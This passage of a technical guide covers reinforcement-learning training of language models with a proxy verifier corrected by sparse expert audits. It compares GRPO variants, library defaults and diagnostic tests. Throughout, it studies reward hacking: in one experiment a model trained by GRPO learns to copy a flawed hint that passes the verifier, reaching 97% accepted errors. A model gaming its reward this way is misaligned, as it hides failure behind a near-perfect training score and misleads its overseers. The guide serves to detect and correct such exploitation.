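The recorded reward therefore has the right average no matter how bad the proxy is, and the earlier proofs for the plain estimator and for mean-centring still hold. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Li and colleagues used the same kind of correction in their Countdown-Code runs.

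A good proxy makes the update much less noisy. The audit draw adds a variance of $(r-h)^2(1-q)/q$ to a completion's recorded reward. With 0/1 rewards and a 5% audit rate, this is 19 if the proxy is wrong and zero if it is right. If the model succeeds half the time and the proxy is wrong on 5% of completions, the variance of $z$ is $0.25 + 0.05 \times 19 = 1.2$, compared with 5 when the best constant guess replaces the proxy and 0.25 when every completion is labeled. The proxy gives a lower variance than the constant guess whenever its error rate is below $p(1-p)$, which is 25% for a prompt solved half the time but only 9% for one solved 10% or 90% of the time.

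### Four accepted errors

Suppose all eight completions in a group are wrong, and the proxy accepts four of them. The true reward is 0 for every completion, so the group should not change the model on average. An accepted error has a recorded reward of 1 if it is not audited and $1 - 1/0.05 = -19$ if it is. A rejected error has a recorded reward of 0, audited or not. Each recorded reward averages to 0, so each expected advantage is also 0 after mean-centring.

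Standardization gives a different result:

| Accepted errors audited | Recorded rewards | Audited error | Other accepted errors | Rejected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | – | +1 | −1 |
| One | −19, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2.64 | +0.47 | +0.31 |

In the second row, the mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 6.44. A particular accepted error is in an unaudited group 81.5% of the time, is the only one audited 4.3% of the time, and shares a group with one other audited error 12.9% of the time. Its average advantage is

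$$0.815 \times 1 \;-\; 0.043 \times 2.64 \;+\; 0.129 \times 0.47 \approx 0.76.$$

Including groups with two or more audits lowers this to 0.75. The correction is unbiased, yet training still makes accepted errors more likely.

With mean-centring alone, an audited error gets an advantage of −17 when it is the only audited completion in its group, and this rare, large penalty cancels the frequent advantages of +0.5 in unaudited groups. A group's standard deviation is 0.5 without an audit and 6.44 with one, so dividing by it makes the audit 13 times weaker relative to the proxy. Audits lose magnitude in the same way when used alone, as described earlier, but here the proxy also produces full-sized updates in the wrong direction in unaudited groups.

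Lower audit rates make the problem worse, even though each correction is larger:

| Audit rate | Recorded reward of an audited error | Average advantage of an accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −99 | +0.95 |
| 5% | −19 | +0.75 |
| 10% | −9 | +0.56 |
| 25% | −3 | +0.21 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 |

Raising the penalty hardly helps. At a 5% audit rate, an infinitely large penalty would lower the average advantage only to +0.74, because it would affect only the groups that contain an audit.

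Audits do work in the right direction when the proxy accepts the whole group. Suppose the proxy accepts all eight completions, but only four are correct. Without an audit, the recorded rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero. An audited error is recorded as −19, and the average advantage of an error is −0.07 with standardization, compared with −0.5 with mean-centring alone. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore cuts the audits' average effect to about a seventh in this group, while it doubled the proxy's effect in the unaudited group above.

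A run that standardizes the corrected reward would probably raise the acceptance rate first, increasing both correct answers and accepted errors. The audits would gain influence only once most completions passed the proxy. By then, the model might have stopped writing correct answers to some prompts. If every completion in a group is an accepted error, the advantages average to zero and the audits cannot move the model towards better answers.

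### Standardizing each reward separately

One possible remedy is to standardize the proxy and the audit correction separately and then add them. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, gives the usual reason, which is that rewards with high variance can dominate the advantage when a trainer adds several rewards before standardizing. An audit correction of −20 added to a proxy of 0 or 1 is an extreme example.

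*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed the method for training with several goals. It starts with an example of two completions in a group, scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If one completion fails both, standardizing the summed rewards gives advantages of ±0.71 whether the other passes one or both. GDPO instead standardizes each reward within the group and adds the results, so the advantages become ±1.41 when the other completion passes both. It then standardizes these sums over the whole batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards.

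In their tool-calling experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to call the right tools and follow an output format. GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format over five runs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO on the summed reward. In mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and answers under 4,000 tokens. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% on AIME problems with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and fewer of its answers exceeded the limit with GDPO. The two methods were closer on larger models, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on several benchmarks.

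These results do not carry over to audit corrections. In the group with four accepted errors, the standardized proxy always gives those errors +1. A single audit produces corrections of $(-20, 0, \dots, 0)$, which standardize to −2.65 for the audited error and +0.38 for everything else. Adding the two parts gives −1.65 for the audited error, +1.38 for the other accepted errors and −0.62 for the rejected ones. Averaged over audits, an accepted error gets +0.93, which is worse than the +0.75 from standardizing the sum. Standardizing the sum at least makes the proxy small relative to a large correction in the same group, whereas here the proxy keeps its full strength in every group.

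Giving the correction a larger weight after standardization can reverse the sign, since this weight does not cancel. But the weight needed to bring the average to zero depends on how many errors the proxy accepted. In a group of eight wrong completions, it is 20 if the proxy accepted one, 13.7 if it accepted four and 21.4 if it accepted seven. A weight above 21.4 would penalize accepted errors in all three cases, but as a tuned penalty and no longer an unbiased correction.

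The method suits rewards for separate goals, such as formatting and correctness, better than it suits an audit correction. The relative sizes of those rewards are usually arbitrary, so putting them on a common scale is reasonable. The audit correction must keep its size relative to $h$, because $h$ and $(r-h)/q$ sum to the true reward on average only if the trainer adds them in their original units.

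The tool-calling experiment also tested GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy was 29.3%, close to that of standard GRPO, but no output had the correct format. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of instability. The reward scales may have contributed, since correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1. When all completions in a group have the same correctness score, the division scales a difference in format up to a full-sized update. Without it, the update stays small. Anyone who removes the division while training for several goals therefore needs to set the reward scales themselves. Adding a corrected proxy to a formatting reward raises this problem, but correcting a single proxy does not.

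Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. Giving that reward only for correct answers worked better. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A project with sparse audits cannot apply this rule directly, because the correctness of unaudited completions is unknown.

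### Keeping the correction outside the standardization

A trainer can also standardize the proxy alone and add the audit correction without dividing it by a standard deviation. Write $c_i$ for the correction, which is $(r_i-h_i)/q$ for an audited completion and 0 otherwise. With a weight $w$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{h_i - \bar h}{\sigma_h} + w\,(c_i - \bar c),$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the group's proxy rewards. The correction is now linear in the audits, so its average is right. But the division has enlarged the proxy term by $1/\sigma_h$, and the correction needs the same factor to cancel it. In the example, $\sigma_h$ is 0.5. With $w = 1$, accepted errors still get $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$ on average, and $w = 2$ brings them to zero.

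For 0/1 proxy rewards in a group of eight that contains both values, $1/\sigma_h$ lies between 2 and 3.02. If the proxy never rejects a correct answer, a fixed weight of 3.1 therefore ensures that no wrong completion the proxy accepts has a positive average advantage and no correct completion has a negative one. The weight does not need to grow as the audit rate falls, because $c_i$ already contains $1/q$.

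| How the trainer combines the proxy and the audits | Average advantage of an accepted error in the example |
|---|---|
| Subtract the mean of the corrected reward, no division | 0 |
| Standardize the corrected reward | +0.75 |
| Standardize proxy and correction separately, then add | +0.93 |
| Standardize the proxy, add the centred correction with weight 1 | +0.50 |
| Standardize the proxy, add the centred correction with weight 3.1 | −0.55 |

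The simplest choice is to mean-centre $z$ and skip the division. Adding a separate correction is useful for keeping an existing GRPO trainer unchanged. Replacing $w$ with $1/\sigma_h$ for each group would remove the overcorrection in mixed groups, but it would be dangerous when the proxy accepts the whole group. Then $\sigma_h$ is zero, and dividing a correction of −20 by a small constant such as $10^{-4}$ would give an advantage of −200,000.

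### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues tested a separate correction on a language model. They also argue that some outside information is necessary. Their argument compares two worlds in which the verifier accepts the same answers, but the correct answers in one world are the accepted errors in the other. The verifier returns the same rewards in both, so any method that relies only on those rewards makes the same updates. An update that reduces errors in one world reduces correct answers in the other, so no such method can guarantee an improvement in both, however much verifier data it collects. An audit reveals which world the model is in, at least for the audited answer.

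Their correction moves against the gradient of the probability of accepted errors. This makes such errors rarer, but it may also reduce correct answers that share features with them. They therefore use projection to remove the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the acceptance rate is the share of correct answers plus the share of accepted errors. The projected correction doesn't affect the growth of this sum, so for a small enough step, any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers. The correction must still be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards errors.

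The experiment uses a custom digit-replacement task. Each prompt gives six digits and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair, so the answer has 12 digits. The verifier checks only the last two. The prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right and whose first ten contain a mistake, so a model that copies the hint passes the verifier with a wrong answer.

They fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct, hint-copying and rejected answers, then trained it with reinforcement learning for 20 rounds. Each round used two prompts with eight completions each, for a total of 320 completions per run. The GRPO part divided the advantages by the group's standard deviation, divided the loss by a fixed length of 192 tokens, and had no KL penalty.

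The audits enter each round in four steps:

1. The trainer audits each accepted completion independently with probability $\rho$ and records $1/\rho$ for an audited error and 0 for everything else.
2. It computes two gradients, one from the verifier's rewards and one from these audit records. Both use a leave-one-out mean and no standard deviation.
3. It subtracts from the audit gradient its component along the verifier gradient, which leaves a direction $v$.
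4. It takes the ordinary GRPO step $d$ computed by the AdamW optimizer and moves the model by

$$\Delta\theta = d - b\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad b = \max\big(\lVert d\rVert,\; 0.25\,\eta\sqrt m\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $m$ is the number of trained parameters. The correction is always at least as long as the GRPO step, and it can change the parameters even when all the verifier's rewards are equal.

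Step 4 divides $v$ by its own length, which normalizes the audits although they never pass through the group standard deviation. This cancels the factor $1/\rho$, because $\rho$ is the same for every accepted completion, and gives the correction the same length whether a round contains one audited error or ten. The resulting step is therefore biased, even though the audit gradient is unbiased. In this experiment the normalization helped the audits, since a single discovered error was enough to match the whole GRPO step.

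The table gives results on test prompts for the starting mixture with 30% correct, 30% hint-copying and 40% rejected examples. The trained rows are averages over five seeds.

| Training | Accepted completions audited | Correct answers | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
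| GRPO with projected correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the final answers, so the training reward looked nearly perfect even though the model had almost stopped solving the task. Accepted errors were already more common than correct answers at the start. This result fits a simple three-answer example in which Moya and colleagues show that the more common of two equally rewarded answers becomes even more common relative to the other.

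Auditing a quarter of the accepted completions instead of all of them reduced the average number of audits per run from 293 to 72 and lowered correctness by only two points. The projection mainly sped up learning. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it, but the version without it ended slightly higher.

This is strong evidence that a modest number of audits can reverse reward hacking on a task where one shortcut explains nearly all the errors. It is weaker evidence about where in the update the audits should enter, because no run put the corrected reward inside the standardization. The model and the number of completions were also small, the audits were always accurate, and the verifier never rejected a correct answer. If the verifier did reject correct answers, auditing only accepted completions would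 never find them. Auditing rejected completions too, at a 5% rate, would record each false rejection it found as +20.

An audit rate of 5% would be a much harder test. At the starting share of accepted errors, a round of 16 completions contains at least one audited error about 81% of the time if $\rho$ is 25%, but only about 27% of the time if $\rho$ is 5%. In the other 73% of rounds, GRPO would train on the verifier's rewards with no correction. A larger batch would reduce this problem.

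### Correcting for known error rates

Another approach models the verifier's mistakes as random noise. Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use two error rates: the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, written here as $e_0$, and the rate at which it rejects correct ones, $e_1$. Their "backward" correction turns the verifier's reward into a substitute that is unbiased. For a 0/1 reward, the standard formula is

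$$\hat r = \frac{h - e_0}{1 - e_0 - e_1}.$$

For a correct answer, $h$ averages $1 - e_1$, so $\hat r$ averages 1. For a wrong answer, $h$ averages $e_0$, so $\hat r$ averages 0. Once $e_0$ and $e_1$ are known, training with $\hat r$ requires no audits.

The formula subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another. Standardization cancels both constants, so if $e_0 + e_1$ is below 1, GRPO computes the same advantages from $\hat r$ as from the uncorrected $h$. With mean-centring alone, the correction only makes the update larger. It can change the relative weight of prompts whose error rates differ, but it changes the relative advantages within a group only if the error rates vary between completions.

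*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) covers GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, and Dr. GRPO, which omits that division. Its method estimates how often noise flips a reward and corrects the policy-gradient update. When the researchers added artificial noise with known rates, the method recovered the lost performance. With an existing reward model and estimated rates, it raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 points in code. A shared linear correction of the rewards would cancel under standardization, so these gains would have to come from other parts of the method, such as the size of the update or error rates that are not shared.

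Researchers disagree about whether noise only slows training. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues ask when verifier errors slow learning and when they reverse it. If errors depend only on whether the completion is correct, the formula above suggests that mean-centred training multiplies the expected update by $1 - e_0 - e_1$, which reverses the update when the two rates add up to more than 1. More completions should then make up for moderate noise. But *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on GSM8K, added false acceptances and false rejections, and varied the number of completions per prompt. The accuracy gap between noisy and clean training persisted even with much more computation.

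The noise model doesn't fit reward hacking. A verifier that accepts a copied hint accepts it every time, so averaging over more samples doesn't help, and $\hat r$ still ranks the copied hint as highly as a correct answer. The error rate also changes as the model learns. In the digit task, the verifier accepted about 56% of wrong answers before reinforcement learning and over 99% after GRPO, so a rate measured at the start would soon be far too low. Random audits during training could keep the estimate current, but the weighted correction makes better use of them because it applies each verdict to the completion that was audited.

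### Reward intervals

*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single proxy score with an interval. A judge model assesses each completion, and a small predictor turns that assessment into a reward. The method uses the predictor's errors on labelled examples to make the interval wide enough to contain the true reward at least 90% of the time. As the model being trained changes, the method gives more weight to the labelled examples that most resemble the model's current completions.

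For completion $i$, let $m_i$ be the midpoint of its interval and $d_i$ half its width. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac1G \sum_{j\neq i} \frac{\lambda}{d_i + d_j + \lambda}\,(m_i - m_j),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly uncertainty weakens a comparison. If every interval has zero width, this becomes $m_i - \bar m$, the advantage in Dr. GRPO. The method never divides by the group's standard deviation, so a small difference between proxy scores stays small.

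The weighting can change an advantage's sign as well as its size. In one training group, a correct completion had a midpoint of 0.738 and the group mean was 0.740, so mean-centring gave it a negative advantage. Its interval was wide, as were those of the six completions ranked above it. The weighting counted these uncertain comparisons less than the comparison with a clearly bad answer, so the correct completion's advantage became positive. The change was tiny, from about −0.002 to +0.003, and standardization would not have enlarged either value much because the group's other rewards varied so widely.

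In a synthetic task with GPT-2-small, Lee and colleagues also compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO advantages computed from a single point in each interval. Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation, gave accuracy 2.7 to 7.8 points higher, whether they used the lower end, the midpoint or the upper end. The full interval method reached 39.4%, against 31.8% for the best single-point version. With three seeds and standard deviations of up to 14 points, none of these differences is reliable.

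In their main experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 labelled mathematics prompts and 1,024 unlabelled prompts from other subjects. Range-GRPO averaged 42.7% on mathematics and 56.6% on the other benchmarks. Their reproduction of TRAPO, which selects unlabelled prompts whose progress during training resembles that of the labelled ones, averaged 40.6% and 52.9%. Training with labels for every prompt gave 41.9% and 57.8%.

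In the main experiment, the labels came from reference answers. The model trained directly on the labelled prompts with 0/1 rewards, and the researchers also used labelled prompts to fit the predictor and calibrate the intervals. A project without reference answers could calibrate the intervals with random audits of current completions, which would reduce the need to adjust for changes in the model. But the 90% guarantee holds only on average over all completions. If accepted errors make up less than 10% of completions, every one of them could have a high, narrow interval that misses its true reward, and Range-GRPO would reinforce them as if those high rewards were nearly certain. The weighted correction accounts for these errors on average, but at a low audit rate it needs many more completions before its results come close to that average.

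## Testing the set-up and reading the warning signs

A training library's defaults determine most of the choices discussed above, and they assume that every completion has a reward. The first step is therefore to find out how the library handles a missing reward.

### Library defaults

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, divides by the group's standard deviation by default. Its `scale_rewards` option can use the batch's standard deviation instead or turn the division off, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation from when 1.6.0 was the latest stable release. verl, an open-source library that began at ByteDance, has the same default and also lets users turn the division off. Both libraries then average the loss over tokens, so their default "GRPO" differs from both the original method and Dr. GRPO.

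The three averaging rules have different names in different libraries. The table adds ms-swift 4.4, whose options appear in ms-swift's *Loss Types*.

| Averaging rule | TRL | verl | ms-swift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each completion, then over completions | `grpo` | `seq-mean-token-mean` | `grpo` |
| Over all tokens in the whole batch | `dapo` (default) | `token-mean` (default) | `dapo` |
| Over the tokens on one device | `bnpo` | – | `bnpo` |
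| Division by a fixed length | `dr_grpo` | `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` | `dr_grpo` |

The `bnpo` option is best avoided because it makes the weight of a verdict depend on which other completions share its GPU. Hugging Face notes that it is identical to sequence averaging when each device has one completion. verl stops with an error if a run on several devices averages over tokens without a batch-wide token count.

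Fixed-length division in verl uses the padded width of the current batch, which may vary, unless the project sets the constant. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists three changes that produce Dr. GRPO: this averaging mode, no division by the standard deviation, and no KL term in the loss. Making only one of these changes gives a hybrid of GRPO and Dr. GRPO.

The name "GRPO" does not reliably indicate how advantages are normalized. *grpo series*, a page in the AReaL library's documentation, lists GRPO with the mean and standard deviation taken over the batch and attributes this to the original paper. Hugging Face gives the original formula with both taken over the group. Defaults can also change between releases, so a project should record the library version with every run.

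### What happens to a missing reward

In TRL, a reward function can return `None` for a completion it does not apply to. Hugging Face says the trainer ignores these values. This description is accurate for the intended use, where a maths reward and a coding reward each cover some of the prompts, but misleading when the only reward comes from an expert.

In Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, as it stood before version 1.6.0, the default calculation adds up each completion's available rewards. A completion with no reward gets a sum of 0 and stays in the group's mean and standard deviation. But if the project selects `normalize_then_sum`, TRL's version of GDPO, the trainer computes each group's mean from the available rewards only. A lone audit then has no effect, as under the omission rule. A setting meant for combining several rewards can therefore determine whether most of the expert's work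 affects training.

verl's function for computing advantages has no special treatment for missing rewards. A NaN, the usual marker for a missing number, would turn every advantage in its group into NaN unless something upstream replaced it. If the project removes unaudited completions first, a lone audit becomes a group of one, for which verl uses a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A success recorded as 20 keeps an advantage of 20, while two audits that disagree get about ±0.71. The lone audit counts 28 times as much as either of the pair, for no good reason.

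*Loss Types* covers neither missing rewards nor the standard deviation, so for ms-swift a project has to check both directly. The check takes a minute in any library. Pass in one group with a reward of 1 and seven missing values, and print the advantages:

- 2.47 and −0.35 mean that the library filled in zeros and divided by the standard deviation.
- 0.875 and −0.125 mean that it filled in zeros and only subtracted the mean.
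- Eight zeros mean that it left the missing values out.

TRL's logs contain the same information. The mean for a single reward function covers only the completions that received a value, while the overall `reward` counts the unaudited completions as zeros. If the expert's raw verdicts average 0.5 at a 5% audit rate, the two logged values are 0.5 and 0.025.

### What published recipes use

Developers of open models normalize advantages and average losses in different ways. As described earlier, Mistral gave a reason for its minibatch normalization, and the DAPO researchers gave one for token averaging. Developers have explained other choices less fully. According to Hugging Face, MiniMax-M1 uses a loss that divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, while the Qwen team's SAPO method averages within each completion first. Hugging Face's account justifies SAPO by its smoother form of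 clipping and gives no reason for the averaging.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, as of stable release 1.10.0, also lists settings for reproducing published models. The GSPO settings use sequence averaging and no KL penalty. The DeepSeek-R1 settings use 16 completions per prompt, a small KL penalty of 0.001, and rule-based rewards for accuracy and format.

Rule-based rewards can score every completion, so a recipe tuned on them is weak evidence of what will work with sparse audits. A project that copies such a recipe still has to test it.

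### A toy problem with a known gradient

The most basic test asks whether the average update is right. Take the toy model from the opening section, which gives the right answer with probability 0.25 and has one parameter, the log-odds of that answer. Its true gradient is 0.1875. Then simulate training steps without changing the parameter:

1. Sample eight answers and audit each with probability 5%.
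2. Record $r/q$ for audited answers and 0 for the rest.
3. Pass these rewards through the library's own advantage and loss functions.
4. Store the gradient, repeat, and average.

Step 3 has to use the library's code, because a rewritten version would test only the rewrite.

The first test can use a single group from the running example. If the first three of the eight answers are right and the expert audits only the first, the update should be 1.56 under Dr. GRPO and 0.24 under GRPO. Neither is near 0.1875, but gaps this large are normal for a single draw. Simulating about 100,000 groups reduces the standard error of the Dr. GRPO average to roughly 0.002.

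The table shows the expected updates when every answer has the same length, with that length factored out. The last column uses mean-centred advantages, so it differs from Dr. GRPO only in the averaging rule. The bottom row replaces the right and wrong answers with behaviours A and B from "Dividing by the standard deviation when one completion is audited". A is usually neat but occasionally disastrous. In this row, the parameter is the log-odds of A, and the model chooses each behaviour half the time.

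| Toy problem | True gradient | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Token averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, every answer audited | 0.188 | 0.380 | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| Right or wrong, 10% audited | 0.188 | 0.048 | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| Right or wrong, 5% audited | 0.188 | 0.024 | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| Behaviours A and B, 5% audited | −0.365 | +0.007 | −0.319 | −0.319 |

(TRL and verl compute the standard deviation with $G-1$, which makes the GRPO values about 6% smaller.)

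Dr. GRPO gives seven-eighths of the true gradient in every row, which matches the proof for mean-centring. GRPO's update has the right sign for pass-or-fail verdicts, but its size depends on the audit rate. In the bottom row, its sign is wrong. Testing only pass-or-fail verdicts would miss this error, so the toy problem needs at least one rare, severe verdict. It also needs more samples, since a severe verdict makes the average much noisier. With a million groups, the standard error for Dr. GRPO is about 0.007, which easily separates −0.319 from zero.

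Testing for bias from unequal lengths needs a different toy problem, with three answers. With only two, the average success rate always lies between their success rates, so sequence averaging with mean-centring cannot reverse the sign of the update. Suppose the model chooses equally often among a 200-token method that works 60% of the time, a 4,000-token method that works 90% of the time, and a 1,000-token method that always fails. The true gradient raises the long method's score four times as much as the short method's, whereas sequence averaging raises the short method's score seven times as much as the long method's.

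The set-up has three parameters, one per method, so cosine is a sensible way to compare update directions. It is 1 when two updates point the same way. Here it is 0.74 for GRPO, 1 for Dr. GRPO and about 0.99 for token averaging within each group.

### Ten times the reward

A toy problem cannot catch a mistake in the pipeline that feeds real verdicts to the trainer. You can test for this by saving one real batch, with its completions and audits, and freezing the model. You then multiply by ten the recorded rewards of one class of audited completions, such as those with severe faults, recompute the gradient, and compare each class's contribution before and after.

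Suppose the batch has 40 audits in 40 different groups, all recorded as +20 or −20, and four are severe faults. With mean-centring, multiplying the recorded values of those four by ten raises their share of the total absolute advantage from 10% to 53%. With standardization, their share stays at 10% because the factor of ten cancels within each group.

Checking the share alone is not enough, because dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch also lets the share rise to 53%. In a batch of 800 completions, however, that division reduces the other 36 audits to about 30% of their previous weight. In a correct set-up, the chosen class contributes ten times as much as before, and groups without a member of that class contribute exactly the same amount as before.

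These comparisons must use the raw gradient, before clipping or the optimizer changes it. Hugging Face lists AdamW as TRL's default optimizer and 1.0 as the default cap on the gradient's norm (its overall length). With that cap, gradients of norm 5 and norm 50 are both scaled down to norm 1. AdamW's first step depends on little more than the sign of each parameter's gradient, so a gradient ten times as large produces almost the same step. A test that measured how far the parameters moved could therefore fail a correct advantage calculation.

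Clipping doesn't belong in this test, but it can still weaken the effect of severe verdicts during training. Logging the gradient norm before clipping shows how often this happens.

### Weights against length and audit rate

The next check measures how strongly each audited completion affects the model. The per-token weight is the number that multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability. A program can compute it by differentiating the loss with respect to the token log-probabilities, so that the result reflects every mask and divisor in the code. A completion's total weight is the sum of its per-token weights.

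Take four audited successes, each with the only audit in its group. The table gives their weights relative to the first row.

| Audit rate | Tokens | Per-token, Dr. GRPO | Per-token, GRPO | Total, Dr. GRPO | Total, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 1 |
| 50% | 200 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 1 |

GRPO wrongly gives all four completions the same total weight. Among completions with the same verdict, the per-token weight should not depend on length and should be inversely proportional to the audit rate $q$. If a plot of real audits shows the per-token weight falling as length rises, that suggests sequence averaging. If the per-token weight stays the same when the audit rate changes, the $1/q$ weight is missing.

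Lambert's *Lecture 4*, part of a course on training with human feedback, gives a smaller example that suits an automatic test. Each token of a 5-token answer should count twice as much as each token of a 10-token answer under sequence averaging, and equally under the other two rules. Lambert warns that token averaging can favour long-winded answers because they contribute more tokens, but longer answers also contribute more terms to the policy gradient itself, so their larger total weight is not a sign of bias.

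Running the check on a single GPU and again on as many GPUs as the real run will use, with the same saved batch, should produce identical weights. A difference usually means some divisor counts only local tokens or local completions.

### Three kinds of silent group

TRL logs `frac_reward_zero_std`, the fraction of completions in groups whose rewards are all the same. Hugging Face interprets such groups as all correct or all incorrect. With a 5% audit rate and a 50% success rate, the metric would be about 82% under the $r/q$ rule, and most of those groups would have no verdict. The metric is also useless when the trainer divides by the batch's standard deviation, because *grpo_trainer.py* then checks that number instead of each group's own and reports 0% as long as any rewards in the batch differ.

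A project should instead count three kinds of silent group separately. The expected numbers for 100 groups of eight are:

| Kind of group | Expected | What a departure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Silent, no audit | 66 | Far more: the trainer is losing verdicts |
| Silent, audited, all recorded rewards equal | 15 | With a guess subtracted before weighting, this should be near 0 |
| Silent, discarded by a filter | 0 | Any: the filter treats missing audits as agreement |
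| Active | 18 | Far fewer: the model rarely succeeds, or audits are missing |

The unaudited count varies by about five from batch to batch, so a count of 80 would be a clear warning. In the 15 audited silent groups, every audited completion failed. With whole-group audits, the first row should read 95, and the second row counts unanimous groups.

The program has to count silent groups before the filter removes them. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, for example, includes a dynamic-sampling function that keeps only prompts whose rewards have a nonzero standard deviation, so a log written after that function would show no silent groups. When experts supply the verdicts, the log should also record how many audits each filter discards.

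### Signs of trouble in a live run

A set-up that passes these tests can still run into problems later, for example if the model's answers get longer or the expert changes the grading scale. Four patterns can be signs of a problem, but each can also have a harmless cause.

| Sign | Likely fault | Innocent explanation | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers get longer but audits do not improve | Division by each completion's length | The prompts have become harder | Measure length and success on a fixed set of prompts, then continue from one checkpoint with and without the length division |
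| The proxy reward rises while the audited reward falls | Standardization has weakened the audit correction | Few audits, or a stricter expert | Pool several hundred audits and have the expert regrade old completions without knowing their age |
| A severe fault moves the model no more than a minor one | Division by the standard deviation | Gradient clipping or AdamW | Repeat the tenfold test on a saved batch, before clipping |
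| Step size changes with the audit rate | Standardization, a missing $1/q$, or division by the number of audits | Fewer audits make each update noisier | Average many simulated audit draws on one fully audited batch |

Lambert lists steadily growing answers as an unhealthy sign and stable or slightly rising length as a healthy one. This rule is too simple for tasks where better answers are longer, such as proofs or reports. If answers stop growing after the switch to dividing by a fixed length, and the audited success rate holds steady, the averaging rule probably caused the growth.

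Some of his other warning signs need adjusting for the trainer's settings. He treats a clipping rate (the share of tokens whose update is cut off by the limit on changes in the policy's probabilities) of 0% as unhealthy. But he also explains that clipping never occurs when the trainer makes a single update per fresh batch, and TRL makes one pass over each batch by default.

The gap between proxy and expert is the most serious of the four signs and the easiest to see by mistake. With 40 audits per step, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Averaging over 25 steps, or 1,000 audits, reduces this to 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect a five-point fall from one 25-step block to the next. The average should use the expert's raw verdicts, reweighted only if audit rates differ between completions.

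Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends checking each part of the reward and auditing the model's behaviour when reward rises but evaluation scores fall. In one of his runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy dropped. He also found that the ranking from a 36-sample evaluation changed when he expanded it to 500 samples, so a small evaluation can suggest a decline that isn't real. For a project with audits, the most direct measure is the share of audited completions that the proxy accepts and the expert rejects. If this share rises while the regraded old completions keep their original marks, the model is learning to exploit the proxy.

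Step size is easy to misread because the norm of a single update includes noise. When noise dominates, halving the audit rate in a correct set-up makes the norm about 1.4 times as large but leaves the average update unchanged. Under GRPO, halving the rate roughly halves the average update, as in the toy problem when the rate fell from 10% to 5%.

To measure the average gradient on real completions, the project can pay the expert once to audit a whole batch. Auditing 800 completions costs as much as 20 ordinary steps at a 5% audit rate. A program can then hide most of the verdicts at random, thousands of times and at any rate, and compare the average of the resulting gradients with the gradient from all 800 verdicts.
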